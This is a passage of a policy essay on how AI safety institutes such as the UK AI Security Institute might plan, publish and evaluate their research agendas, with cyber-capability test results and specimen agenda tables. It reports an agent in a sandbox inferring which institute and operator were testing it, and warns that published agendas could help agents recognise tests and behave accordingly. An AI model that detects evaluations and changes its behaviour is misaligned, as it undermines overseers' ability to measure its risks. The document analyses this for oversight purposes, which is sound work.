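| Can a new model help someone make a biological weapon? | High only if the result could change the safeguards | 2nd of 76 | A priority | Government for classified work, outsiders for much of the rest |
| How much is AI speeding up AI development? | High if officials would respond to the answer | Unranked, too few ratings | A priority | Probably government, which could ask for companies' records |
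| Do developers fix the flaws an institute reports? | High, because the institute could change how it reports them | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Somebody independent of the developers |

The survey puts tests for biological and similar dangers near the top. The 2026 Consensus agrees that the danger is serious, and reports that several developers' own tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. But this is a reason to do fewer such tests. If officials already treat every leading model as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, another alarming result changes nothing, as in the 20 per cent row of the invented example. A study of whether the safeguards on an open-weight model survive retraining would be more useful, because its result could affect whether the developer releases the model.

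The question about developers fixing flaws shows a bigger gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy, and the Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, so neither could recommend that an institute study its own effectiveness, however valuable the answer might be.

The methods work better in sequence than when an institute picks only one. An institute could collect questions from users and experts, remove those already answered, and ask who would act differently depending on the result. It could then roughly estimate the value of each remaining question, using high and low probabilities, and compare that value with the staff time required. If a question ranks near the top with one probability and near the bottom with the other, spending a few days narrowing the range may be more useful than starting the study. Finally, the institute could leave to others the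 work they can do just as well.

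## What are the objections to publishing a multi-year agenda?

Critics can object that AI changes too quickly for a multi-year agenda and that publishing one helps attackers, or developers who want to pass the tests. They can also object that companies control what an institute can study, that governments can censor the list, and that ministers can cite open questions as a reason to delay regulation. These objections rule out some kinds of agenda, such as one that fixes an institute's tests for several years or relies entirely on access to unreleased models, but they don't justify keeping every question private.

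### AI moves too fast

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has struggled to build tests of hacking ability faster than models beat them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI warned at the time that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

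AISI's next network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks but left none in this one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in the first time AISI used the network. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

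| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

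AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the December results don't show what a member of the public could do. The success rates no longer separated the two strongest models, but AISI could still compare them by cost. The median was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor.

AISI's estimates of the pace of progress also went out of date. It tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two new models then exceeded both trends. The models now succeed too often for AISI to calculate this length unless it limits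 how much computing they can use.

AI models have also improved quickly at tasks other than hacking. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent in September. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, though the model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

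The American planning cycle is slow by comparison, even though its plans cover only a year. Agencies had to propose their questions for fiscal year 2027 about a year before the work was due to start. If the American centre had proposed to find out whether a model could attack a simulated company network from start to finish, AISI would have answered the question in April 2026, six months before the American work was due to start.

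However, questions generally outlast the tests used to answer them. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI planned to test models on more realistic networks. It was still pursuing that aim in December 2026, when it used Zero Energy to test whether models could find their own way into a carefully designed network (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zero Energy had no active defenders, so AISI still has to find out whether models can beat a security team that fights back.

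Asking the same question over time can also be useful. AISI has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for two leading models AISI reported on in July 2026. Officials can use the trend to estimate how long they have before a new ability becomes available to everyone.

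Some research questions do become outdated. AISI's planned study of how much AI helps beginners to hack made sense when a person had to do much of the work. Now that a model can break into a hardened network by itself for $168, it matters more who can get such a model without safeguards. The 2025 agenda also barely mentioned AI that builds AI, which the directors warned the Prime Minister about 18 months later. If AISI had fixed that agenda until 2029, it would have kept the study of beginners and left out urgent work on AI that builds AI.

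An institute can therefore keep a few broad questions for several years if it chooses its tests separately from the questions and can replace the tests at any time. It should also review the questions at least every six months and be free to add one between reviews.

### Publishing helps attackers and developers

Publishing a priority question reveals what an institute doesn't know. If an institute asks how to detect a particular method of stealing an AI model, thieves learn that it may not be able to detect that method yet. Developers could benefit too, because a company that knows which tasks its model will be tested on can train the model on those tasks and get a better score without making it any safer.

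A published agenda might also help an AI agent guess what a test is for and behave accordingly, if the agent can work out which institute is testing it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to reveal little about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

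A published test can lose its value even if developers don't cheat. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Older flaws have had more time to end up in training data, which may explain part of the difference. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more.

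The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends selective disclosure, which means deciding how much to reveal to each of three audiences:

- **The public** gets enough to understand and judge the results, but nothing that would help somebody misuse a model.
- **Trusted bodies**, such as governments and other institutes, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls.
- **Developers** may need the full details of a flaw so that they can fix it.

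When an institute tests whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, for example, the test questions and correct answers could themselves be dangerous, so the institute would share them only with vetted recipients who need them. It would tell the public how it wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish some made-up examples. For jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, the Canadian institute also wants testers to consider what a reader could work out from the published details.

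For example, readers could learn from AISI's April 2026 test of GPT-5.5 how quickly the model's safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that worked across the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem.

To limit training to the test, the Canadian institute recommends keeping some test questions private and comparing models' scores on the private and published ones. If a model gets 90 per cent on the published questions and 60 per cent on private ones of similar difficulty, testers should suspect that it was trained on the published questions and rely on the lower score. A developer can use the released questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so withholding a handful is not enough. The institute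 thinks testers have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, but says they still disagree about how large.

Most priority questions need much less protection than test data. An institute reveals little to attackers by asking how well the safeguards on open-weight models survive retraining, since researchers already discuss the problem openly. To do well on this question, a developer would have to make its safeguards harder to remove, which is what the institute wants. Narrower questions are easier to game, such as whether a model refuses 200 particular prompts.

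A few questions may be too sensitive to publish. OMB tells agencies to document the design of an evaluation before they start it, but lets them take national security into account. An AI institute could put its sensitive questions in a confidential annex and tell the public how many there are and roughly what they cover. Someone outside the institute, such as a legislative committee with security clearance, would need to check the annex. Otherwise the institute could use secrecy to hide questions that were merely embarrassing.

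An institute can publish most of its questions while keeping most of its test material private. Including the tests themselves in the agenda would be a mistake.

### Companies decide what an institute can study

AISI's voluntary access to unreleased models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

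The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and points out that Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could demand access.

Seventeen days is short, but an institute may have only a few weeks with a model before release. If AISI had promised to answer a question about that autumn's American models, it could have missed its deadline because a foreign government had interrupted its access. Good relations with the companies wouldn't have prevented that.

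Partial access also limits what an institute can learn. Transformer reports that after OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to the jailbreak, AISI couldn't properly test whether the final version worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked. AISI could therefore determine whether the original safeguards were weak, but not whether the public was getting a safe product. The Zero Energy results also depended on a company's help, because AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off.

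Publishing an agenda could make the problem worse by giving companies early warning of unwelcome questions. A developer that expected an embarrassing answer could offer less access or provide the model too late for a long study. The September interruption isn't evidence of this, because the White House made the request and, according to the official, applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

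An institute can still do a lot without unreleased models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, in its comparison of open and closed models. AISI has also posted an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, a pilot study of AI's effect on workers' productivity, and research on how people use chatbots for political information.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it work with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, to write a research agenda on a subject such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, so this work would probably have to replace some of the testing.

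Testing released models can't fully replace testing before release, because an institute will find some dangers only after the public already has the models. If it tests only open-weight models, the hacking abilities it measures will also be about four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

An institute can plan for uncertain access by stating in its agenda what access each question requires and what it will do if a company refuses. For example, an institute might want to know how well pre-release tests predict later misuse. Without early access, it could compare the developer's published results with incidents after release. The answer would be less reliable because the developer chose what to publish, but the institute could still report a finding.

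The institute could also publish why it failed to answer a question. A legislature deciding whether to make access compulsory would find it useful to know, for example, that three of ten questions went unanswered because companies withheld models.

### Governments can steer or censor the list

OMB approves departments' priority questions, so it could remove an unwelcome one before anyone outside government saw it. For example, the Commerce Department might want to ask whether voluntary agreements with AI companies lead the companies to fix dangerous flaws, but an administration that preferred such agreements to regulation might not want the question asked.

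OMB tells agencies to give evaluators an appropriate level of independence from policymaking and to make sure that nobody designs an evaluation to reach a particular result. These standards protect how evaluators answer a question, but they're little help if OMB never approves the question.

Governments have already redirected the first two institutes. In 2023 the British government included bias among the harms its institute would study. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and bias was not among the six risk areas in its agenda that May. The Commerce Department rewrote the American centre's mandate in June 2025 to emphasise security and competition. In February 2026 NIST said the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network's discussions about how to test AI.

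Officials can also influence an institute's work by choosing who leads it. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the American centre. Transformer cites a report that the department changed its mind during his onboarding.

Some of this steering is legitimate. Elected governments pay for the institutes, and a minister is entitled to put research on cyberattacks ahead of research on bias. Removing a question because the answer might embarrass the government is much harder to defend.

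A public agenda can't stop a government from doing this, but it makes some of the changes visible. Readers can see that the National Science Foundation dropped its questions on harassment and climate change by comparing its 2022 and 2027 lists. If both lists had been private, readers would have had to guess from the studies the foundation published.

However, publishing could also make the steering more effective. Researchers can sometimes pursue an awkward question quietly within a broad programme. If they have to submit a list of three to five questions for political approval, they may leave that question out themselves. This concern is realistic, because the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had removed embarrassing details from the public versions of their capacity assessments.

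An institute would therefore be unwise to make its department's evidence plan its only agenda. The American centre could turn the 21 research questions on its blog into its own agenda, outside OMB's approval process, and offer one or two of them to the Commerce Department for its plan. The department could still tell the centre to take the list down, but it would have to do so publicly.

If an institute publishes a draft agenda before it asks for approval, readers can compare the draft with the final version. The Environmental Protection Agency published its draft 2027 plan before sending it to OMB for clearance, but OMB was supposed to have approved the questions themselves months earlier. An AI institute would need to publish its proposed questions before submitting them for that earlier approval, and later keep a dated record of each question it removed and why.

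### Open questions become a reason to wait

The longer an agenda runs, the longer a reluctant minister can cite it as a reason not to regulate. For example, a three-year study of whether safeguards work could be used to put off a rule on safeguards for three years.

More generally, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. Familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones, and AI companies choose much of what outsiders see. A lack of evidence may therefore reflect who holds the data more than how safe the technology is.

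The *Science* paper that proposed using the Evidence Act for AI makes many of the same points. Both papers describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited scientific uncertainty, and both argue that governments should seek out evidence instead of waiting for it. They also support more disclosure by companies, independent testing and monitoring of harm after release.

The *Science* researchers and Casper's group differ mainly over what a government should make compulsory while the evidence is incomplete. The *Science* researchers would require disclosure but only encourage testing before release. They want disclosure duties to be proportionate and evidence about each risk to guide where governments intervene. Casper and his colleagues think the first aim of regulation should be to produce the evidence. They don't think a government should have to prove that a model is harmful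 before requiring the information that would show whether it is. Their 15 regulatory goals include independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

An institute may plan to study whether developers fix the flaws it reports. If it has no right to see their records, the developers can leave the question unanswered for as long as they like, then point to the lack of an answer. Casper and his colleagues have the stronger argument here, because voluntary cooperation gives companies control over some of the evidence that might justify regulating them.

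Hacking is a good example of the danger of waiting for better evidence, which arrived only once models already had the capability. In July 2025 the *Science* researchers listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence, along with biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs. The Next Web reports that by December 2026, AISI had found that its results supported OpenAI's rating of two models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

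The earlier invented example, with a £10 million safeguard against a 10 per cent chance of a £200 million loss, shows how much the interim policy matters. Suppose a study would settle the question with certainty but take half of the model's life, and that costs and losses build up evenly over that life.

| Policy | Expected cost during the study | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
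| Require the safeguard and do no study | None | None | £10 million for the model's whole life |
| Study, with no safeguard until the answer | £10 million | £0.5 million | £10.5 million |
| Study, with the safeguard until the answer | £5 million | £0.5 million | £5.5 million |

If the government leaves the model unprotected while it waits for the study, it does worse than if it had never commissioned one. The same study saves £4.5 million, before subtracting its own cost, if the government requires the safeguard in the meantime. Going without protection might be the better interim policy if the safeguard were very expensive or the danger much less likely, but someone should choose that policy deliberately.

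Governments sometimes act before they are certain. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Casper and his colleagues want rules like this because they produce evidence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also responded to the AISI directors' warning despite its stated uncertainty. But his Cabinet committee and his call for an international agreement placed no new duty on developers, so his response is weak evidence that open questions don't delay regulation.

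An agenda is much harder to use as an excuse for delay if every question has a deadline and an interim policy. For a question about safeguards, the government could keep a precaution in place until the institute answers, and decide in advance what happens if the answer is late. AISI and the American centre can't commit their governments to any of this, but they can state in the agenda which decisions shouldn't wait for their research.

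## What should an institute's agenda and yearly evaluation plan contain?

For each question on its agenda, an institute should state which decision the answer could affect, when that decision will be made, who is responsible for the work, and what result would end it. Its yearly evaluation plan should cover the institute's own performance, such as whether developers fix the flaws it reports. Searches found no completed programme evaluation of any AI safety institute, so the first institute to try one would have little precedent to follow.

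### Has anyone evaluated an institute?

The U.S. Department of Commerce came closest with its planned 2025 evaluation of the US AI Safety Institute. The department promised to post finished evaluations online unless legal restrictions prevented it, but NIST may never have carried out the 2025 evaluation.

In its annual report for 2025–26, the British science department that housed AISI said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, published its first report on trends in AI capabilities, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). These are activities, and none of them shows whether AI became any safer.

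DSIT put AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust". DSIT's only indicator under that heading is the share of adults who have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 66 per cent in mid-2025. That share does not depend on how many dangerous flaws AISI finds in the models it tests.

The department has budgeted £240 million for AISI over the four years to 2029–30. It also runs the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026), a minister in the department, promised to monitor and evaluate the fund against its objectives, including whether it helps important AI companies to grow and stay in Britain. I found no similar promise for AISI.

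Outside commentators have mostly praised AISI and worried about its powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, building tools that other organisations use, and recruiting good staff. They don't say how many of those vulnerabilities the developers fixed. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether AISI is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

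MPs have examined AISI twice. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee found that the institute couldn't access some developers' models for testing before release. The government replied that it would put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still described access as voluntary. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The government and Parliament are responsible for filling those gaps, so the list is little evidence of how well AISI does its job.

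The committee's chair, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI did give evidence in October.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government departments, published its financial audit of DSIT's accounts in July 2026, according to NAO's *Science and innovation*. I found no NAO study of AISI's value for money.

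French auditors have examined their country's AI spending in more depth, though they looked at the national AI strategy and not at INESIA, the French institute. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) found that the government launched the strategy's second phase without a prior evaluation. The court published its own evaluation of the first phase's research work only in April 2023, well over a year after the government had announced the second phase. After the launch, the government had to move money to generative AI, which it hadn't anticipated, and by June 2025 it had used only 35 per cent of the €1.1 billion planned for the phase. An earlier evaluation wouldn't necessarily have prevented either problem.

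The court's procedure would suit an AI institute. The court announced its study in February 2025, spent March to May investigating about 20 public bodies, and interviewed around 50 people. It then asked the officials concerned to reply to its provisional findings, held hearings, and published in November. A thorough outside evaluation of an institute could therefore take most of a year.

### What a yearly evaluation could ask

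The U.S. Department of Commerce distinguishes outcome evaluations, which measure whether a programme achieved its aims, from impact evaluations, which compare the results with what would have happened without the programme. An outcome evaluation could count the flaws that developers fixed after an institute reported them, but it usually couldn't show that the reports caused the fixes. Impact evaluations are hard for an institute. It deals with a handful of large developers and one government, so evaluators can seldom find a comparison group. The four designs below are practical, but each has serious weaknesses.

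#### Did testing change a release decision?

For every model an institute tested in a year, evaluators could reconstruct what the developer did with the results. Before the institute shared its findings, the developer would record its planned release date, its safeguards and the flaws it already knew about. Evaluators would later compare this record with the released product, read dated internal documents and interview staff at the developer and the institute separately. A postponed release would be strong evidence that the findings influenced the developer if its meeting minutes cited them, but a delay alone would be weak evidence because companies postpone releases for many reasons.

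Evaluators would also need a category for cases they can't settle. For example, OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak should count as "fix unconfirmed" until somebody checks it.

The main weakness is that developers hold the documents and have reasons to distort their answers. A company might credit the institute to please a government that could regulate it, or claim it already knew about an embarrassing flaw. The design also misses problems that developers fix before handing over a model because they expect a test. These fixes could be an institute's most valuable effect, but they leave no finding for evaluators to trace.

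#### Did developers adopt the guidance?

An institute could survey developers before it publishes guidance and again a year later, asking which recommended practices they follow and requesting a document as proof. AISI can no longer run the first survey for the guidance that Daws reported on in October 2026, but it could ask developers when they adopted each practice. The American centre could still survey developers before NIST publishes the final version of the centre's guide to measuring uplift.

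It would have to move quickly by the Commerce Department's standards. The National Weather Service, another part of the department, tested a survey of emergency managers and other partners in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. OMB cleared the final questions in 2022. The service awarded a contract for the survey platform in 2023 and planned to release the survey in 2024.

A rise in adoption doesn't prove that the guidance worked, because companies may be improving anyway or responding to a new law. Evaluators can partly correct for this by asking about similar practices that the guidance leaves out. Suppose four of ten developers follow a recommended practice before publication and seven follow it a year later, while adoption of a comparable practice outside the guidance rises from four to six. The guidance plausibly accounts for only one of the three new adopters, and with only ten companies even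 that difference could be due to chance. Developers may also adopt a practice on paper without becoming any safer.

#### Did forecasts of capability come true?

AISI wants to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tests it. An institute could write down such predictions as probabilities, give them to an outside body for safekeeping, and score them afterwards with the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

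Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If somebody at AISI had given a model a 20 per cent chance of breaking into Zero Energy by the end of 2026, that forecast would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Evaluators should also compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend. The rule's prediction depends on when they apply it. AISI's November 2025 estimate implied that the length of hacking tasks models can complete would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while its February 2026 estimate implied a factor of 5.9.

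An institute may make only a dozen forecasts a year, and one unexpectedly strong model can make several of them wrong at once, so a single year's average score means little. Staff can also raise their score by choosing events that are easy to forecast, unless an outsider helps choose them. The forecasts should be about what models can do with their safeguards off. Otherwise, a warning that led a developer to strengthen its safeguards would look like a wrong forecast.

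#### Did ministers use the findings?

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's role as building an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions. By that standard, evaluators should look for government decisions that changed because of the institute's evidence.

Ministers know about the institute's work. Narayan cited its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities were growing in a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). But a citation is weak evidence that ministers use the work, since a minister can quote a finding to support something already decided.

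Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a published debate, contains better evidence. In it, a minister told Parliament that AISI had tested the models Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies and regulators. But the minister added that many basic precautions also help against the new capabilities. The government might therefore have given much the same advice without the tests.

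To find out, an institute could ask officials shortly before and after a briefing to write down what they intend to do. Six months later, evaluators would check what the officials did and interview them about their reasons. This works only if officials are candid and evaluators can see confidential papers. Ministers also hear from many people at once, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham did before he responded to the AISI directors' warning.

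### A specimen agenda entry

The dates, costs and NCSC decision in the example entry below are invented. The entry addresses a question that AISI left open in December 2026, when its Zero Energy network had no active defenders. The last column lists the earlier failing each field is meant to prevent.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Why the field is there |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often can the strongest available model take over a hardened company network while a professional security team defends it? | The NRC asked how to become "a more modern, risk-informed regulator", so almost any improvement counted |
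| Decision and date | By 30 September 2027, the NCSC decides whether to tell operators of essential services to disconnect their most critical systems from office networks | US agencies seldom named a decision in advance |
| Policy until then | The NCSC tells operators to assume that a security team won't stop such an attack | Ministers can cite an open question as a reason to wait |
| Method | 30 attempts with defenders and 30 without, using the same model and computing limit | The Department of Agriculture's plan for its farm-loan study mentions no comparison group |
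| Data and access | A leading closed model with its safeguards off, by 1 May 2027. If the developer refuses, the best open-weight model | A White House request interrupted AISI's access for 17 days |
| What stays secret | Network design, attack logs and the defenders' methods. AISI publishes the success rates | AISI published no objectives at all for dual-use science |
| Owner | A named team leader at AISI, and a named NCSC official who will receive the answer | The international network assigned nobody to its questions on synthetic content |
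| Cost | 2.5 staff-years, 90 days of hired defenders and about $10,000 of computing | The first US learning agendas had no dedicated funding |
| Result that closes it | A report by 31 July 2027, with a clear answer if the model beats the defenders in none of the 30 attempts or in at least seven | NSF marked a question as completed after describing a programme's participants |
| Reason to drop it | The NCSC decides early, or the model can't take over even the undefended network | NSF cancelled one study but still linked its question to a different one |

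GSA's *A Guide to Developing Your Agency's Learning Agenda*, written for US agencies, has a good test for the first field, which is whether an agency can describe the work that would answer the question. The guide's fictional department narrows "How can we reduce public nuisances?" to whether a new sign reduces littering. An institute could narrow "How dangerous is AI hacking?" to the question above in the same way.

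The thresholds depend on the decision the result will inform. Suppose the NCSC would relax its advice only if a security team kept the model's success rate below 10 per cent. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail 30 times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so 30 failures would be good evidence that the rate is lower. Seven or more successes in 30 attempts would suggest that the rate is higher, because a model with a 10 per cent rate would have that many less than 3 per cent of the time. If there were between one and six successes, AISI would still close the question on time by reporting that it couldn't tell, and the NCSC would keep its cautious advice.

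Most of the cost is people. At $168 an attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 60 attempts would cost about $10,000, although attempts against defenders may take longer. The 90 days cover three defenders working for a day on each of 30 attempts. Reusing Zero Energy would save AISI months of work. The models have already beaten it, but it is still suitable because the study measures how much difference the defenders make.

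### A specimen evaluation entry

The matching evaluation entry, also invented, combines outcome measurement with the tracing of documents and interviews.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Why the field is there |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many of the serious flaws that AISI reported between January and June 2027 did developers fix within 90 days, and how many had they already found themselves? | NIST's planned evaluation wouldn't have checked whether developers changed their models |
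| Decision and date | By 31 January 2028, AISI decides whether to move testers from finding flaws to checking fixes, and whether to ask ministers for a legal right to retest | The U.S. Department of Commerce planned only for findings to "drive future responses and initiatives" |
| Method | Log each flaw, get the developer's dated records, retest after 90 days and interview both sides | AISI couldn't confirm OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5 |
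| Data and access | AISI's reports, developers' records of known flaws, and the released models. Flaws that nobody can check form a separate total | Developers can leave a question unanswered by withholding records |
| What stays secret | Details of the flaws and companies' names. An outside body with security clearance reads the full version | Some US agencies left embarrassing gaps out of their public assessments |
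| Evaluator | People with security clearance from outside AISI | NIST planned to use the US institute's own staff |
| Cost | 1.5 staff-years, plus two hours per flaw for AISI's testers | Some US agencies spent evaluation money on planning |
| Result that closes it | Published totals by 30 November 2027, even if some developers refuse to take part | The NRC's workforce evaluation ran late |

The separate totals matter because a simple count could mislead. Suppose AISI reports 40 flaws and developers say they have fixed 30. Retesting confirms 22 of the fixes and shows that three flaws remain, but the other five fixes can't be checked. The developers' records show that they already knew about eight of the 22 flaws. AISI can then reasonably claim credit for 14 fixes, or 35 per cent of the flaws it reported, compared with the developers' figure of 75 per cent. The five unchecked fixes could raise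 AISI's share to 48 per cent at most. Even 35 per cent may be too high, since developers might later have found some of the 14 flaws themselves.

If AISI reports enough flaws to developers, it could add a small experiment. After 30 days, it could send developers a reminder for a random half of the less serious flaws, and compare how many they fix in each half. It should always send a reminder for a really dangerous flaw. The experiment would show whether reminders are worth sending, though it wouldn't measure the effect of AISI as a whole. The US patent office planned a similar comparison for 2025, between applicants who get extra information and applicants who don't.

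AISI should publish the evaluation's design before the work starts, as OMB advises agencies to do, so that nobody can redefine "fixed" after seeing the results. It could also adopt the French court's right of reply. AISI and the developers would see a draft and could have their responses printed with the final report, but the evaluators would decide the findings.

An institute without records of what happened to past flaws may have to spend its first year setting up those records. For example, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which had more than $48 billion for broadband, planned a 2025 evaluation only to work out what data it would need to measure the programme's impact later.

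### How often to revise each part

An institute needs to review its questions more than once a year, but it doesn't have to rewrite everything that often. The staff times below are rough estimates for an agenda with ten questions.

| Part | When to revise it | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| First edition, including consultation | Once | 75 days |
| List of questions | Every six months, with a new list every four years | 10 days per review |
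| Decisions, dates, owners, costs and access | Every three months | 1.5 days each time |
| Tests and methods | Whenever models outgrow them, with a dated note | An hour per change |
| Confidential annex | Every six months, with the outside body that checks it | 2 days each time |
| Yearly report on every question | Every year | 5 days |
| Evaluation plan | Every year, with the design fixed before work starts | 15 days |

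That adds up to about 50 days a year once the agenda exists, or less than a quarter of one person's time. The first year would take about 125 days. For AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, this is a small share of staff time even if technical staff do all the work. The evaluation itself takes much more time, about 330 working days (1.5 staff-years). A small institute might prefer to run an evaluation every two years, or share evaluators with another country's institute.

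When an answer is due should depend on when the decision will be made. GSA suggests that if an agency updates a policy every five years, a long-term question can run on the same schedule. Most decisions about AI are made more often than that, and some have no fixed date. If the NCSC brought its decision forward to June, AISI would have to report on the attempts it had finished by then.

AISI should change its evaluation questions less often than its tests. A single year's figure for fixed flaws would be hard to interpret, because one careless developer or one unusually good month of testing could shift it. If AISI used the same definitions for three years, it could see whether developers were becoming more responsive and whether its own changes had helped.
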